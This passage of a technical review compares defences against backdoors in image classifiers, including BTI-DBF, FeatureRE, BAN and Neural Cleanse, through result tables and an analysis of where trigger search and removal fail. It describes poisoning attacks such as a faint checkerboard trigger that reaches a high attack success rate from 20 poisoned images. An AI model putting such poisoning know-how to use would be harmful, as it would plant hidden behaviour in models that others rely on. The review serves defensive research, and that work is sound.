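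This version is called BTI-DBF (U), for unlearning. A second version, BTI-DBF (P), leaves the classifier unchanged and purifies its inputs. It trains another UNet to undo the generator's changes while leaving clean images nearly as they were, and every image passes through this network before it reaches the classifier. The backdoor stays in the weights, as it does after FeatureRE's neuron flip. Both versions use the same trigger search, but results for one don't necessarily hold for the other.

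### How close the generated triggers come

Xu and colleagues compared the search with three pixel-space methods, including Neural Cleanse, and with FeatureRE and UNICORN. For each attack, they trained ten CIFAR-10 networks with different target labels and ran every method five times on each network. The table first gives the distance between the hidden features of images with the reconstructed trigger and those of images with the planted trigger (lower is better). It then gives the share of the 50 trials in which the method identified the attacker's label. Distances are comparable only within a row.

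| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.20 / 100% | 22.52 / 82% | 18.34 / 100% | 7.81 / 100% |
| Blend | 6.49 / 100% | 33.10 / 92% | 2.19 / 96% | 1.79 / 100% |
| WaNet | 0.41 / 16% | 0.85 / 18% | 0.50 / 86% | 0.15 / 100% |
| Input-Aware | 0.09 / 18% | 0.13 / 22% | 0.09 / 18% | 0.03 / 100% |
| Clean-label | 0.09 / 100% | 0.24 / 88% | 0.37 / 100% | 0.09 / 100% |
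| BppAttack | 11.75 / 16% | 11.79 / 16% | 12.38 / 34% | 6.38 / 98% |

Random guessing would find the target label 10% of the time, so Neural Cleanse does little better than chance on WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack. The other two pixel-space methods find it at most 28% of the time on any of these attacks. BTI-DBF's objective does not include a target label, so its near-perfect score is good evidence that its generator had found the backdoor in these networks.

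FeatureRE's scores are harder to interpret, because this test requires the altered images to fool the whole network and FeatureRE's search doesn't. The distances also call for caution, since Neural Cleanse's distance for Input-Aware is only 0.09, yet the method finds the right label in 18% of trials. Xu and colleagues leave this mismatch to future work.

The choice of layer matters more for BTI-DBF than for FeatureRE. BTI-DBF identified the target label of an Input-Aware backdoor in 16% of trials when a ResNet18 was split after the 15th layer, compared with 100% when it was split after the last convolutional layer.

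### Removal results with 5% of the training data

For removal, every method received 5% of the clean training images, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10, about 1,960 for GTSRB and 2,500 for a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell gives the ASR and then the BA of a ResNet18.

| Dataset and attack | Before repair | I-BAU | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 99.88% / 92.82% | 1.33% / 90.67% | 35.42% / 91.53% | 1.36% / 92.00% |
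| CIFAR-10, Blend | 97.31% / 93.08% | 0.56% / 88.57% | 40.50% / 92.86% | 7.92% / 91.60% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 99.59% / 94.53% | 2.88% / 90.66% | 0.02% / 93.75% | 0.94% / 90.82% |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 99.41% / 94.07% | 9.63% / 91.11% | 0.39% / 93.23% | 1.22% / 91.91% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 88.83% / 94.65% | 1.60% / 93.12% | 10.49% / 94.54% | 4.51% / 90.48% |
| CIFAR-10, BppAttack | 99.99% / 93.88% | 3.97% / 88.35% | 100% / 91.85% | 5.02% / 90.98% |
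| ImageNet, patch | 99.98% / 73.23% | 98.91% / 71.59% | 48.82% / 72.42% | 7.62% / 70.49% |
| ImageNet, Blend | 99.99% / 72.38% | 98.41% / 53.47% | 99.99% / 72.54% | 5.42% / 71.11% |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 99.85% / 74.44% | 95.94% / 72.87% | 5.39% / 73.86% | 3.38% / 70.35% |
| ImageNet, Input-Aware | 99.76% / 73.76% | 15.22% / 54.61% | 27.48% / 72.66% | 5.52% / 69.93% |
| ImageNet, BppAttack | 99.83% / 63.33% | 96.09% / 58.92% | 99.65% / 61.43% | 8.58% / 60.69% |

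(The clean-label figure for BTI-DBF is uncertain. The paper's ablation tables give 1.11% instead of 4.51%, apparently because the results of the two versions were swapped somewhere.)

BTI-DBF is the only method that brings the ASR below 10% in every row, and it loses at most about four points of BA. Its advantage is mostly on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU also stays below 10% throughout and has a lower ASR than BTI-DBF on four of the six attacks, though it loses more BA on most of them. On GTSRB, both methods reduce all five backdoors to below 0.4%, and I-BAU keeps slightly more BA each time.

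FeatureRE achieves a lower ASR than BTI-DBF and 1.3 to 2.9 points more BA on the CIFAR-10 networks with WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors. Its neuron flip fails elsewhere, most clearly on BppAttack, where the ASR stays at 100%. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has reason to prefer BTI-DBF, although BTI-DBF's fine-tuning has no advantage over the flip for warps and generated triggers on small images.

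Two more baselines, NAD and AWM, retrain the network. NAD performs much better with 2,500 images than it did with 100 in FeatureRE's test. It reduces the ASR for WaNet to 6.94%, compared with 27.52% in that test, and BA drops by about three points instead of eight. The ASR is still 17.45% for Input-Aware and 98.90% for BppAttack. AWM, which masks weights sensitive to triggers, leaves the ASR above 10% on all six CIFAR-10 attacks.

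None of the removal baselines is a pixel-space method. Xu and colleagues used Neural Cleanse and its relatives only for reconstruction, so their results, like FeatureRE's, don't show whether pixel-space unlearning would also have removed these backdoors. They also didn't include plain fine-tuning as a control. The closest substitute is the all-zero mask, which keeps the fine-tuning but replaces the reconstructed trigger with an arbitrary change to the features. With that mask, the ASR was 28.39% for WaNet, 33.87% for Input-Aware and 84.44% for BppAttack, so finding the right features did contribute to the repair in these networks. But training on arbitrary feature changes could also interfere with forgetting, so the comparison doesn't show what fine-tuning on clean images alone would have done.

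BTI-DBF (U) gives mostly similar results in the remaining tests. It brings the ASR below 3% for all-to-all versions of five attacks, including WaNet (1.04%) and Input-Aware (1.48%), and keeps it below 6% on three further architectures, one of them a vision transformer. On the full ImageNet with 1,000 classes, it lowers WaNet's ASR from 96.13% to 2.84%, while BA drops by 2.7 points. On a face dataset with a "natural" backdoor, whose trigger is an object already present in the photographs, the ASR falls to 2.86%, but BA drops by 8.6 points. The paper cites ISSBA but doesn't test it, so Input-Aware is the only tested attack that uses a network to compute a separate pattern for each image.

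Xu and colleagues also attacked their own method. They fine-tuned a patch-backdoored network so that the features BTI-DBF would attribute to the backdoor also classify clean images correctly, which should confuse the search for the mask. BTI-DBF (U) still reduced the ASR to 0.78%. They suggest that repeating the search in every round helps against this attack.

### The mask fills with ones

The objective for the mask does not penalize the mask's size, so *BAN* points out that the search can score well by marking nearly all features as benign. The first loss is then as low as the network allows. The leftover features are all zero, which gives the network nothing to base a prediction on. If it assigns equal probability to each of ten classes, its loss is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. The second term rewards this loss as if the leftover features had caused a wrong prediction.

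The toy network shows how this can score better than the correct mask. Each cell below is the loss on the kept features minus the loss on the leftover ones, so lower is better.

| Clean image | Mask (1, 1, 1, 0) | Mask (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat: (3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.01 − 1.21 = −1.20 | 0.01 − 1.10 = −1.09 |
| Dog: (0.4, 2.8, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.01 − 1.34 = −1.33 | 0.02 − 1.10 = −1.08 |
| Target class: (0.3, 0.2, 4, 0.5) | 0.06 − 0.37 = −0.31 | 0.01 − 1.10 = −1.09 |

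The correct mask does slightly better on the cat and the dog, because the small amount of $a_4$ in those images points to the wrong class. It does much worse on the target-class image, where $a_4$ points to the right class. On average, the mask of ones does better, with −1.08 against −0.95 for the correct mask. With more classes, the images from outside the target class would count for more, which could make the correct mask better on average. In either case, the search uses no triggered images, so the only evidence about a backdoor neuron is its faint activity on clean ones.

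*BAN* adds a penalty $\lambda|m|$ to the objective, where $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's entries. The next table compares the two versions on ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10, where each mask has 8,192 entries. The mask sizes and losses come from one network per attack, and the detection counts come from 20.

| Attack | Mask size, original → with penalty | Loss on leftover features, original → with penalty | Detected out of 20, original → with penalty |
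|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8,054 → 2,259 | 2.17 → 0.26 | 5 → 18 |
| Blend | 8,118 → 2,085 | 2.22 → 0.20 | 0 → 20 |
| WaNet | 7,703 → 7,401 | 2.39 → 2.34 | 7 → 18 |
| Input-Aware | 7,895 → 7,899 | 2.25 → 2.25 | 19 → 20 |
| BppAttack | 7,260 → 7,148 | 2.78 → 2.80 | 20 → 20 |

For the patch and Blend, the original mask marks more than 98% of the features as benign, and the loss on the rest is slightly below that of a uniform guess. Detection is therefore poor, at 25% for the patch and 0% for Blend. The penalty raises these rates to 90% and 100%, and there are no false alarms among 20 clean networks with or without it. Input-Aware and BppAttack are detected almost as well without the penalty, apparently because their backdoor features are strong enough on clean images to stay out of the mask.

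Even with the penalty, the mask doesn't isolate the backdoor features as first described. With the smaller mask, the patch network's leftover features have a loss of only 0.26 on clean images. They mostly produce the correct label, so they must include many benign features as well as the backdoor's. Detection probably improves because the generator can now change the backdoor features.

The results are also sensitive to the penalty's weight. In an example from *BAN*, a weight of 0.7 left a mask size of 7,898, while 0.8 cut it to 597 and raised the loss on the kept features to 0.99. The experiments use 0.75. The benefit is less consistent on larger images. Out of ten networks in each setting, the number of WaNet networks detected rose from four to six on Tiny-ImageNet and from six to nine on the 200-class ImageNet subset, but the number of Input-Aware networks detected on Tiny-ImageNet fell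 from nine to eight. The improved version also falsely flagged 6 of 20 clean VGG16 networks.

These detection rates are hard to reconcile with the BTI-DBF paper, where the method identified the target label of patch, Blend and WaNet backdoors every time. But that paper took the most frequent prediction as the target label in networks known to be backdoored, while *BAN* tested whether the method would flag a network at all. The strength of the backdoor may also matter. *BAN* poisoned 5% of the training images for its patch attack. When *BAN* varied this rate, the loss on the leftover features was 0.35 at 5% and 2.06 at 10%, so the backdoor's features were much easier to separate at the higher rate. BTI-DBF would therefore have more trouble detecting a backdoor trained on fewer poisoned images.

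A full mask should also undermine the repair. The generator would learn to return its input unchanged, the two label terms in the fine-tuning loss would become the same, and the feature term would be zero, leaving only plain fine-tuning. This fits *BAN*'s independent removal test, in which a Blend backdoor still had an ASR of 100% after BTI-DBF (U).

### Whole-image triggers that the search did not recover

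BTI-DBF also struggled with Blend in another replication, on CIFAR-10 networks, in *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025). The generator recovered a patch trigger and the purifier removed it, but the pattern recovered for Blend looked very different from the planted one, and the purified images were poor. *REFINE* shares three authors with BTI-DBF, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause, although the paper was presenting a competing defence.

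They tested the purifying version only. Its ASR differs sharply from the one in the original paper:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, original paper | CIFAR-10, *REFINE* | ImageNet subset, original paper | ImageNet subset, *REFINE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.23% | 5.60% | 7.90% | 6.17% |
| Blend | 1.00% | 61.52% | 1.41% | 97.67% |
| WaNet | 1.60% | 4.37% | 0.14% | 92.17% |
| Clean-label | 1.11% | 88.92% | not tested | 73.81% |

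For the Blend trigger, BTI-DBF uses random noise, while Chen and colleagues use a picture of Hello Kitty, both at a ratio of 0.1. A picture has shapes and edges, so its features may overlap more with those of ordinary objects. The ImageNet subsets also differ, with 100 classes in one and 50 in the other. But neither difference obviously explains why the purifier stops almost every warped image in the first paper and hardly any in the second.

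Chen and colleagues blame the defender's lack of knowledge about the trigger. They argue that a search without this knowledge often finds "pseudo-triggers", changes that exploit a network's ordinary weakness to adversarial perturbations. A purifier trained on these may damage benign features and leave the real trigger in place. BTI-DBF's generator can produce pseudo-triggers because its training objective rewards any change that moves the leftover features. The explanation remains a conjecture for Blend, since Chen and colleagues show example images but don't test whether the recovered patterns are adversarial perturbations.

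Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, report a more complete failure. Their trigger makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker across the whole image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a pattern that flips at every pixel stands out statistically even when it is faint. The attacker adds it only to images of the target class, and all the labels stay correct. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 of the 50,000 training images, with each pixel changed by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, gave an ASR of 95.72%.

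BTI-DBF had access to 5% of the clean data in tests on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class ImageNet subset. The network's predictions for the generated images were spread almost evenly over all the classes, whereas a successful trigger search would have led it to assign most of them to the target class. The generated CIFAR-10 images looked just like clean ones.

Yang and colleagues suggest that BTI-DBF has to separate the trigger from the image content spatially, which is impossible when the trigger covers the whole image. That can't be the whole reason, because BTI-DBF's mask selects hidden features, not regions of the image. In the original BTI-DBF experiments, BTI-DBF (U) also lowered the ASR of a chessboard pattern that covers the whole image from 100% to 0.00%, with a loss of about two points of BA.

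A mask full of ones would explain both symptoms. The generator would return clean images unchanged, and a balanced set of clean images yields an even spread of predictions. With only 0.04% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor may also respond too weakly to clean images for the mask to exclude it, as *BAN*'s results at low poisoning rates would suggest. Yang and colleagues don't report the mask, so this explanation is untested. They also did not fine-tune the network on the generator's output.

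## The BAN comparison: removal methods tested on the same five attacks

The FeatureRE and BTI-DBF papers both omit a basic control: fine-tuning the backdoored network on clean images alone. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (a different group from the Xu and colleagues who built BTI-DBF) compared this control with FeatureRE, BTI-DBF and their own method on the same five attacks. Plain fine-tuning nearly eliminated three of the five backdoors without any reconstructed trigger.

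### The experiment

The networks are ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Two have backdoors with triggers that a fixed pixel mask and pattern can describe: a 3 by 3 patch, and a Blend of random noise at a ratio of 0.2. Each was planted by poisoning 5% of the training images. The other three networks have WaNet, Input-Aware and BppAttack backdoors, trained with the settings from the attacks' original papers or official code.

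BAN does not reconstruct a trigger. It searches instead for *neuron noise*, a small change to the network's weights that makes its predictions on clean images as wrong as possible. The search multiplies each weight by $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ can be at most 0.3 in size on CIFAR-10, so a weight of 2 can end up anywhere between 1.4 and 2.6. In a clean network, this noise scatters images over many wrong labels, but in a backdoored one it tends to push them towards the target label, because the backdoor's neurons offer a short route to a wrong answer. BAN then fine-tunes the weights $w$ so that the network gives the true label with and without the noise:

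$$\min_{w}\; L\big(M_{w}(x),\,y\big)+0.5\,L\big(M_{(1+\delta)\odot w}(x),\,y\big).$$

Plain fine-tuning uses the same loss without the second term. Both methods run for 25 epochs on clean images that the network did not see in training, equal in number to 5% of the training set. The fine-tuning version of BTI-DBF also gets 5%. Each cell below gives the ASR, then the BA.

| Attack | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF (U) | BAN |
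|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.41% / 93.37% | 87.81% / 92.93% | 99.79% / 93.15% | 13.12% / 91.26% | 1.97% / 92.06% |
| Blend | 100% / 94.60% | 99.99% / 93.07% | 39.28% / 93.20% | 100% / 91.86% | 4.10% / 92.72% |
| WaNet | 99.37% / 93.57% | 1.10% / 93.05% | 0.03% / 93.67% | 4.89% / 90.30% | 0.91% / 92.05% |
| Input-Aware | 97.88% / 93.17% | 0.46% / 94.11% | 0.0% / 92.73% | 1.59% / 89.54% | 1.48% / 92.78% |
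| BppAttack | 99.93% / 94.29% | 4.46% / 93.85% | 98.13% / 94.21% | 2.73% / 90.61% | 2.58% / 92.54% |
| Average | 99.32% / 93.80% | 38.76% / 93.40% | 47.45% / 93.39% | 24.47% / 90.71% | 2.21% / 92.43% |

FeatureRE and BTI-DBF do well on the warp and the sample-specific trigger, which pixel-space reconstruction cannot express. They do worst on the simpler triggers. FeatureRE leaves the patch backdoor fully working, and BTI-DBF does the same for Blend. On average, FeatureRE leaves a higher ASR than fine-tuning without a reconstructed trigger.

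BAN is the only method that works on all five attacks, but this comparison comes from the BAN paper, which tuned BAN more carefully than the other two methods. The paper checked BAN's learning rate, number of epochs and noise weight on BppAttack, one of the five test attacks, and ran the other methods on default settings. Differences of a point or two in ASR also mean little, because BAN's ASR had a standard deviation of 0.72 points over five runs on BppAttack, and a second table in the paper lists its ASR on Blend as 1.04% instead of 4.10%.

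### What plain fine-tuning already removes

On WaNet and Input-Aware, plain fine-tuning gives a lower ASR than BTI-DBF and a BA 2.8 to 4.6 points higher. On BppAttack, fine-tuning's ASR is 1.7 points higher, but its BA is also 3.2 points higher. In these networks, BTI-DBF's mask, generator and repeated search brought no clear benefit over training on the same number of clean images.

Some of BTI-DBF's success on warps and generated triggers may therefore come from the fine-tuning alone. In the BTI-DBF paper, however, fine-tuning with an all-zero mask left ASRs of at least 28% on these three attacks, possibly because those networks were harder to repair.

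FeatureRE's results on WaNet and Input-Aware don't have this problem. Flipping neurons involves no retraining, so the fall in ASR from over 97% to almost zero must come from the neurons in the mask. For these two attacks, FeatureRE evidently found neurons that the backdoor depends on. A defender with 2,500 clean images could get nearly the same result by fine-tuning, but one with only 100 images might not.

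The results of plain fine-tuning depend heavily on how the defender does it. In the Neural Cleanse paper, a single epoch barely affected the patch backdoors. In the DISTIL paper, BppAttack still worked after fine-tuning on 1% of the clean data plus Neural Cleanse's triggers, whereas Xu and colleagues reduced its ASR to 4.46% with more data and no triggers.

### Do patch backdoors have weaker features?

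Xu and colleagues propose that methods that search hidden features struggle with simple triggers such as patches because these change the last layer's features less distinctly than warps or generated patterns do. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF add constraints to their searches to capture strong backdoor features, which may cause them to overlook weak ones.

The evidence is the loss on the features that BTI-DBF's mask leaves out when the size penalty is added. A high loss is supposed to mean that these features include the backdoor features and lead the classifier to the wrong label. The loss is low for the patch attack and Blend, and high for the other three attacks.

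A high loss on this measure can have more than one cause. The losses for WaNet (2.34) and Input-Aware (2.25) are close to that of a uniform guess, as we would expect if the leftover features carried almost no information. Only BppAttack's loss (2.80) is well above that level, which suggests that its leftover features push the network toward wrong classes.

BppAttack is also the attack that the explanation fits worst. If FeatureRE fails when backdoor features are weak, it should do best on BppAttack, which has the strongest ones, but it leaves the ASR at 98.13%. This is unlikely to be a fluke, because the BTI-DBF paper reports 100% for the same combination. Feature strength may still explain BTI-DBF's results, since its mask has to separate backdoor features from benign ones using only clean images, but FeatureRE must have a different problem with BppAttack.

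One possible explanation is the number of features involved. In the networks that Xu and colleagues measured, the leftover part amounts to about 1,040 of the 8,192 features for BppAttack, 790 for WaNet and 290 for Input-Aware, while FeatureRE's mask can cover only about 410. But flipping about 160 features disabled WaNet in FeatureRE's own tests, so the count alone is inconclusive. Another possible explanation is the assumption that triggered images share nearly the same values at the marked neurons. BppAttack's rounding and dithering may produce more varied activations than the search allows. Xu and colleagues test neither explanation.

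The BAN paper's settings may also have contributed to FeatureRE's failure on the patch. The paper reports that FeatureRE's default settings could not detect even patch backdoors, so for detection it loosened the limit on spread to 1.2 (from 0.25 in FeatureRE's paper), the limit on pixel change to 0.2, and the mask limit to 6%. But it says it used the defaults for removal. If these were the same defaults, the search may have found nothing, which would explain the ASR of 99.79% on the patch. The BTI-DBF paper reports an ASR of 35.42% for FeatureRE on its own patch networks, which is poor but far from a complete failure.

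### The amount of poisoning

The five attacks differ in poisoning rate as well as trigger. Xu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images for the patch and Blend attacks but used the original settings for the other three. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* gives the original rate for Input-Aware as 10%.

That difference could explain much of the apparent gap between trigger types, because at a poisoning rate of 10% the loss on the patch's leftover features comes close to the values for WaNet and Input-Aware. A patch is therefore not inherently weak in the last layer. Xu and colleagues did not run FeatureRE or BTI-DBF on the patch networks with more poisoning, so their results don't show whether either method does better there. BAN's repair left an ASR between 1% and 4% at every poisoning rate from 1% to 50%.

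The effect of plain fine-tuning can depend heavily on the poisoning rate. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a larger benchmark, tested eight attacks against nine defences at five poisoning rates, with the same settings throughout. On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning reduced Input-Aware's ASR to 1.72% when 10% of the images were poisoned, but left it at 89.34% when 5% were. The 10% result agrees with the 0.46% in the *BAN* paper, but the 5% result shows that plain fine-tuning does not reliably remove Input-Aware backdoors.

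Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning makes the network fit clean images less well, so that fine-tuning has to change its weights more. They support this with a clean-label attack, for which the network, before repair, classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. But a clean-label attack poisons only images of the target class, and on CIFAR-10 one class is exactly a tenth of the training set. At the 10% rate, the network is therefore trained on no unmodified images of that class, which would explain the lower accuracy. Input-Aware poisons images from all classes, and its BA differs by less than a point between the two rates. It is therefore still unclear why fine-tuning works on Input-Aware at 10% and fails at 5%.

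### Detecting the backdoor first

Xu and colleagues also compared detection methods. For each attack, they used 20 networks of each of three architectures (ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121) and gave the detectors 1% of the training data. The table combines the architectures and shows how many of the 60 networks per attack each method flagged. The BTI-DBF results are for the version with the added penalty on its mask.

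| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, improved | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-Aware | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse raises no false alarms and finds nearly every patch and Blend backdoor, more than any of the three methods that search hidden features, but it finds no Input-Aware backdoors. On GTSRB, it likewise flagged all 20 patch networks and none of the 20 Input-Aware networks. Reconstructing triggers from hidden features is clearly better than its pixel-space search for detecting Input-Aware and BppAttack.

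The newer methods also flag clean networks, so their advantage is smaller than it appears from the detection counts. UNICORN flags a third of the clean networks, so some of its correct detections may come from finding ordinary adversarial perturbations instead of the backdoor. Xu and colleagues had to adjust its settings by hand, and stricter settings might have reduced both the false alarms and the detections. FeatureRE flags one clean network in six, compared with about one in 20 in its own paper.

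WaNet is an intermediate case, with Neural Cleanse detecting 34 of the 60 networks, although Nguyen and Tran reported that their WaNet networks passed its test on every dataset. In *SoK* (2023), an independent study of how a trigger's properties affect an attack, Neural Cleanse flagged WaNet on ResNet and VGG but could not accurately identify the target label, and it missed the backdoor on GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Detecting a backdoor but identifying the wrong label is of limited use for removal, because the defender would then unlearn a trigger for a label the attacker did not choose.

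### All-to-all attacks, larger images and a transformer

Xu and colleagues also trained all-to-all versions of the three newer attacks.

| All-to-all attack | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF (U) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 91.86% / 93.60% | 18.03% / 92.65% | 91.96% / 93.33% | 1.72% / 91.30% | 1.11% / 92.29% |
| Input-Aware | 90.62% / 92.96% | 3.72% / 93.19% | 91.20% / 93.06% | 3.72% / 91.36% | 1.13% / 92.31% |
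| BppAttack | 84.68% / 94.45% | 1.58% / 93.90% | 83.87% / 94.32% | 2.05% / 90.16% | 1.38% / 93.23% |

FeatureRE has no effect, leaving the average ASR at 89%. This failure was almost guaranteed, because Xu and colleagues consider FeatureRE a method for single-target attacks and had it search only for label 0. In its own paper, FeatureRE searched pairs of classes and did repair a model attacked with an all-to-all patch. The table therefore shows only that repairing one target label does not stop an attack that uses ten.

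BTI-DBF clearly improves on plain fine-tuning against the all-to-all WaNet backdoor, with an ASR of 1.72% compared with 18.03%. Its search does not need a target label, which helps when an attack has several.

On larger datasets, plain fine-tuning again removes the three newer backdoors, and BTI-DBF becomes less practical. The next table covers Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels.

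| Dataset and attack | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | BTI-DBF (U) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, WaNet | 99.85% / 58.32% | 1.3% / 51.53% | 0.96% / 39.49% | 0.86% / 50.69% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Input-Aware | 99.32% / 58.54% | 1.72% / 51.86% | 0.60% / 38.79% | 0.76% / 50.04% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BppAttack | 99.89% / 60.63% | 0.15% / 57.72% | 0.40% / 46.84% | 0.10% / 57.66% |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 99.74% / 77.01% | 0.78% / 66.71% | 1.0% / 63.47% | 0.58% / 69.95% |
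| ImageNet subset, Input-Aware | 99.75% / 76.72% | 0.42% / 69.91% | 1.24% / 64.33% | 1.30% / 72.18% |
| ImageNet subset, BppAttack | 99.88% / 78.56% | 0.82% / 70.89% | 3.10% / 67.02% | 2.68% / 72.59% |

Every method brings the ASR below 4%, but BTI-DBF loses between 11 and 20 points of BA. The BTI-DBF paper reports losses of at most about four points on a 100-class ImageNet subset. Part of the difference may be that these networks are harder to fine-tune with any method, since plain fine-tuning also loses 3 to 10 points. The test includes no patch or Blend network, so it covers only the attacks that plain fine-tuning had already removed on CIFAR-10.

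The results were different on a Swin transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Plain fine-tuning reduced Input-Aware's ASR only from 88.71% to 54.63%, BTI-DBF left it at 61.16%, and BAN lowered it to 9.8%. Blend was hard for every method to remove. Its ASR was 100% after plain fine-tuning or BTI-DBF and 26.20% after BAN.

Blend is the most persistent of the five backdoors overall. On ResNet18, it also kept an ASR of 97.24% after ANP, an older method that uses similar noise to choose which neurons to prune. Blend shows that a trigger can resist removal without being a warp or varying from image to image.

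### Pixel-space unlearning in BackdoorBench

The *BAN* paper includes Neural Cleanse only for detection. Wu and colleagues report removal results for Neural Cleanse and a plain fine-tuning control on CIFAR-10 in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*. Both methods used 5% of the training data, and Neural Cleanse added its reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images. The table gives the ASR on PreAct-ResNet18, a close variant of ResNet18.

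| Attack | 10% poisoned: before | Plain fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | 5% poisoned: before | Plain fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.03% | 1.48% | 1.27% | 88.74% | 4.49% | 1.17% |
| Blend | 99.92% | 96.11% | 99.92% (no repair) | 99.61% | 98.78% | 99.61% (no repair) |
| SIG | 98.27% | 2.37% | 98.27% (no repair) | 97.09% | 96.42% | 97.09% (no repair) |
| ISSBA | 97.86% | 74.79% | 0.58% | 94.91% | 87.46% | 0.80% |
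| Input-Aware | 98.26% | 1.72% | 0.76% | 90.20% | 89.34% | 90.20% (no repair) |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 17.10% | 7.53% | 85.50% | 31.32% | 85.50% (no repair) |

In the cells marked "no repair", the ASR is unchanged and the BA is practically the same as before, so Neural Cleanse evidently classified these networks as clean and did not modify them. Wu and colleagues confirm that detection is the weak point. When they repeated the tests with five random seeds, detection was very unstable, and the ASR fell sharply when detection succeeded but stayed high when it failed.

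When the unlearning does run, it works much better on these triggers than one would expect from the mask-and-pattern formula, most clearly on ISSBA. No single pixel pattern can reproduce ISSBA's trigger, yet unlearning Neural Cleanse's pattern reduces ASR to below 1% at both poisoning rates and lowers BA by about two points. Plain fine-tuning leaves ASR at 74% or higher, so the improvement must come largely from the reconstructed trigger.

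A likely reason is that the network responds to more than the exact trigger. Wu and colleagues found that an ISSBA backdoor trained on one hidden string is likely to respond to many other strings of the same length. A network that responds to so many strings may also respond to some fixed pattern, which the pixel search can find and the defender can then unlearn. *SoK* found that Neural Cleanse flagged ISSBA on three of four architectures, though it identified more than one target label.

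The results on other architectures are similar. Wu and colleagues tested WaNet, Input-Aware and ISSBA at 10% poisoning on four architectures, or 12 networks, if we exclude EfficientNet-B3, on which several of the attacks failed. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR to between 0.58% and 8.49% in seven of these networks. In the other five, including all three VGG-19 networks, it raised no alarm and changed nothing. Fine-tuning on clean images would have been enough for some of those five, since it reduced Input-Aware's ASR to 2.69% on DenseNet-161 and WaNet's to 4.14% on MobileNetV3. On these networks, a defender who waited for Neural Cleanse to raise an alarm would have been worse off.

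In some exceptions, the repair runs but still fails. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports such a case for an Input-Aware network with 1% of the training images poisoned. Neural Cleanse raised the BA from 91.51% to 93.23%, so some retraining evidently took place, but the ASR was still 82.31%. Plain fine-tuning left it at 66.97%. The reconstructed pattern may have had little to do with the backdoor.

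*BackdoorBench* also measures how many triggered images receive their true label after repair, which the FeatureRE and *BAN* papers do not. For ISSBA with 10% poisoning, the share is 87.04% after Neural Cleanse, close to the BA of 90.99%, so the network classifies triggered images almost as accurately as clean ones. Fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes, reduced Input-Aware's ASR to 0.04%, but only 44.54% of triggered images received their true label. FeatureRE could have a similar problem on Input-Aware despite its ASR of 0.0%.

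These results are only loosely comparable with those in the *BAN* paper. Both studies use CIFAR-10, similar networks and 5% of the data for fine-tuning. But Blend is a Hello Kitty picture in *BackdoorBench* and random noise in *BAN*, and the WaNet backdoors start at an ASR of 86% to 90% in one study and 99% in the other. Such details matter a lot. With 5% poisoning in both studies, plain fine-tuning leaves the patch's ASR at 4.49% in one and 87.81% in the other. A small difference between Neural Cleanse's result in one paper and BTI-DBF's in the other therefore does not show which method is better.

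It is safer to compare each method with plain fine-tuning in the same study. For WaNet with 10% poisoning, adding Neural Cleanse's trigger lowers the ASR from 17.10% to 7.53%. BTI-DBF's trigger gives no improvement in the *BAN* paper, although little improvement was possible after plain fine-tuning. Searching hidden features therefore has a much clearer advantage in detection than in removal, where pixel-space unlearning often works if the defender knows that there is a backdoor and has found its target label.

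None of these comparisons includes a filter backdoor. The extended edition of the benchmark, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), has 20 attacks, including the newly added BppAttack, and 32 defences, but no Instagram-style filter. It also leaves out FeatureRE, UNICORN, BTI-DBF and BAN. The main evidence on removing filter backdoors is still the FeatureRE paper's own test, in which the neuron flip left an ASR of 0.29%. That test did not compare the flip with plain fine-tuning or pixel-space unlearning.

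## Whether the backdoor survives when its trigger is unlearned

Nearly all the removal results so far measure the ASR with the attacker's own trigger. A low ASR therefore shows only that the repaired network no longer responds to that trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues argue that the network often still responds to others. They define an *alternative trigger* as an image change that activates the planted backdoor without resembling the planted trigger, and they report that such triggers still work after several kinds of repair. If they are right, a defender who reconstructs one trigger and fine-tunes on it may stop that trigger from working but leave the backdoor in place.

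### The backdoor direction

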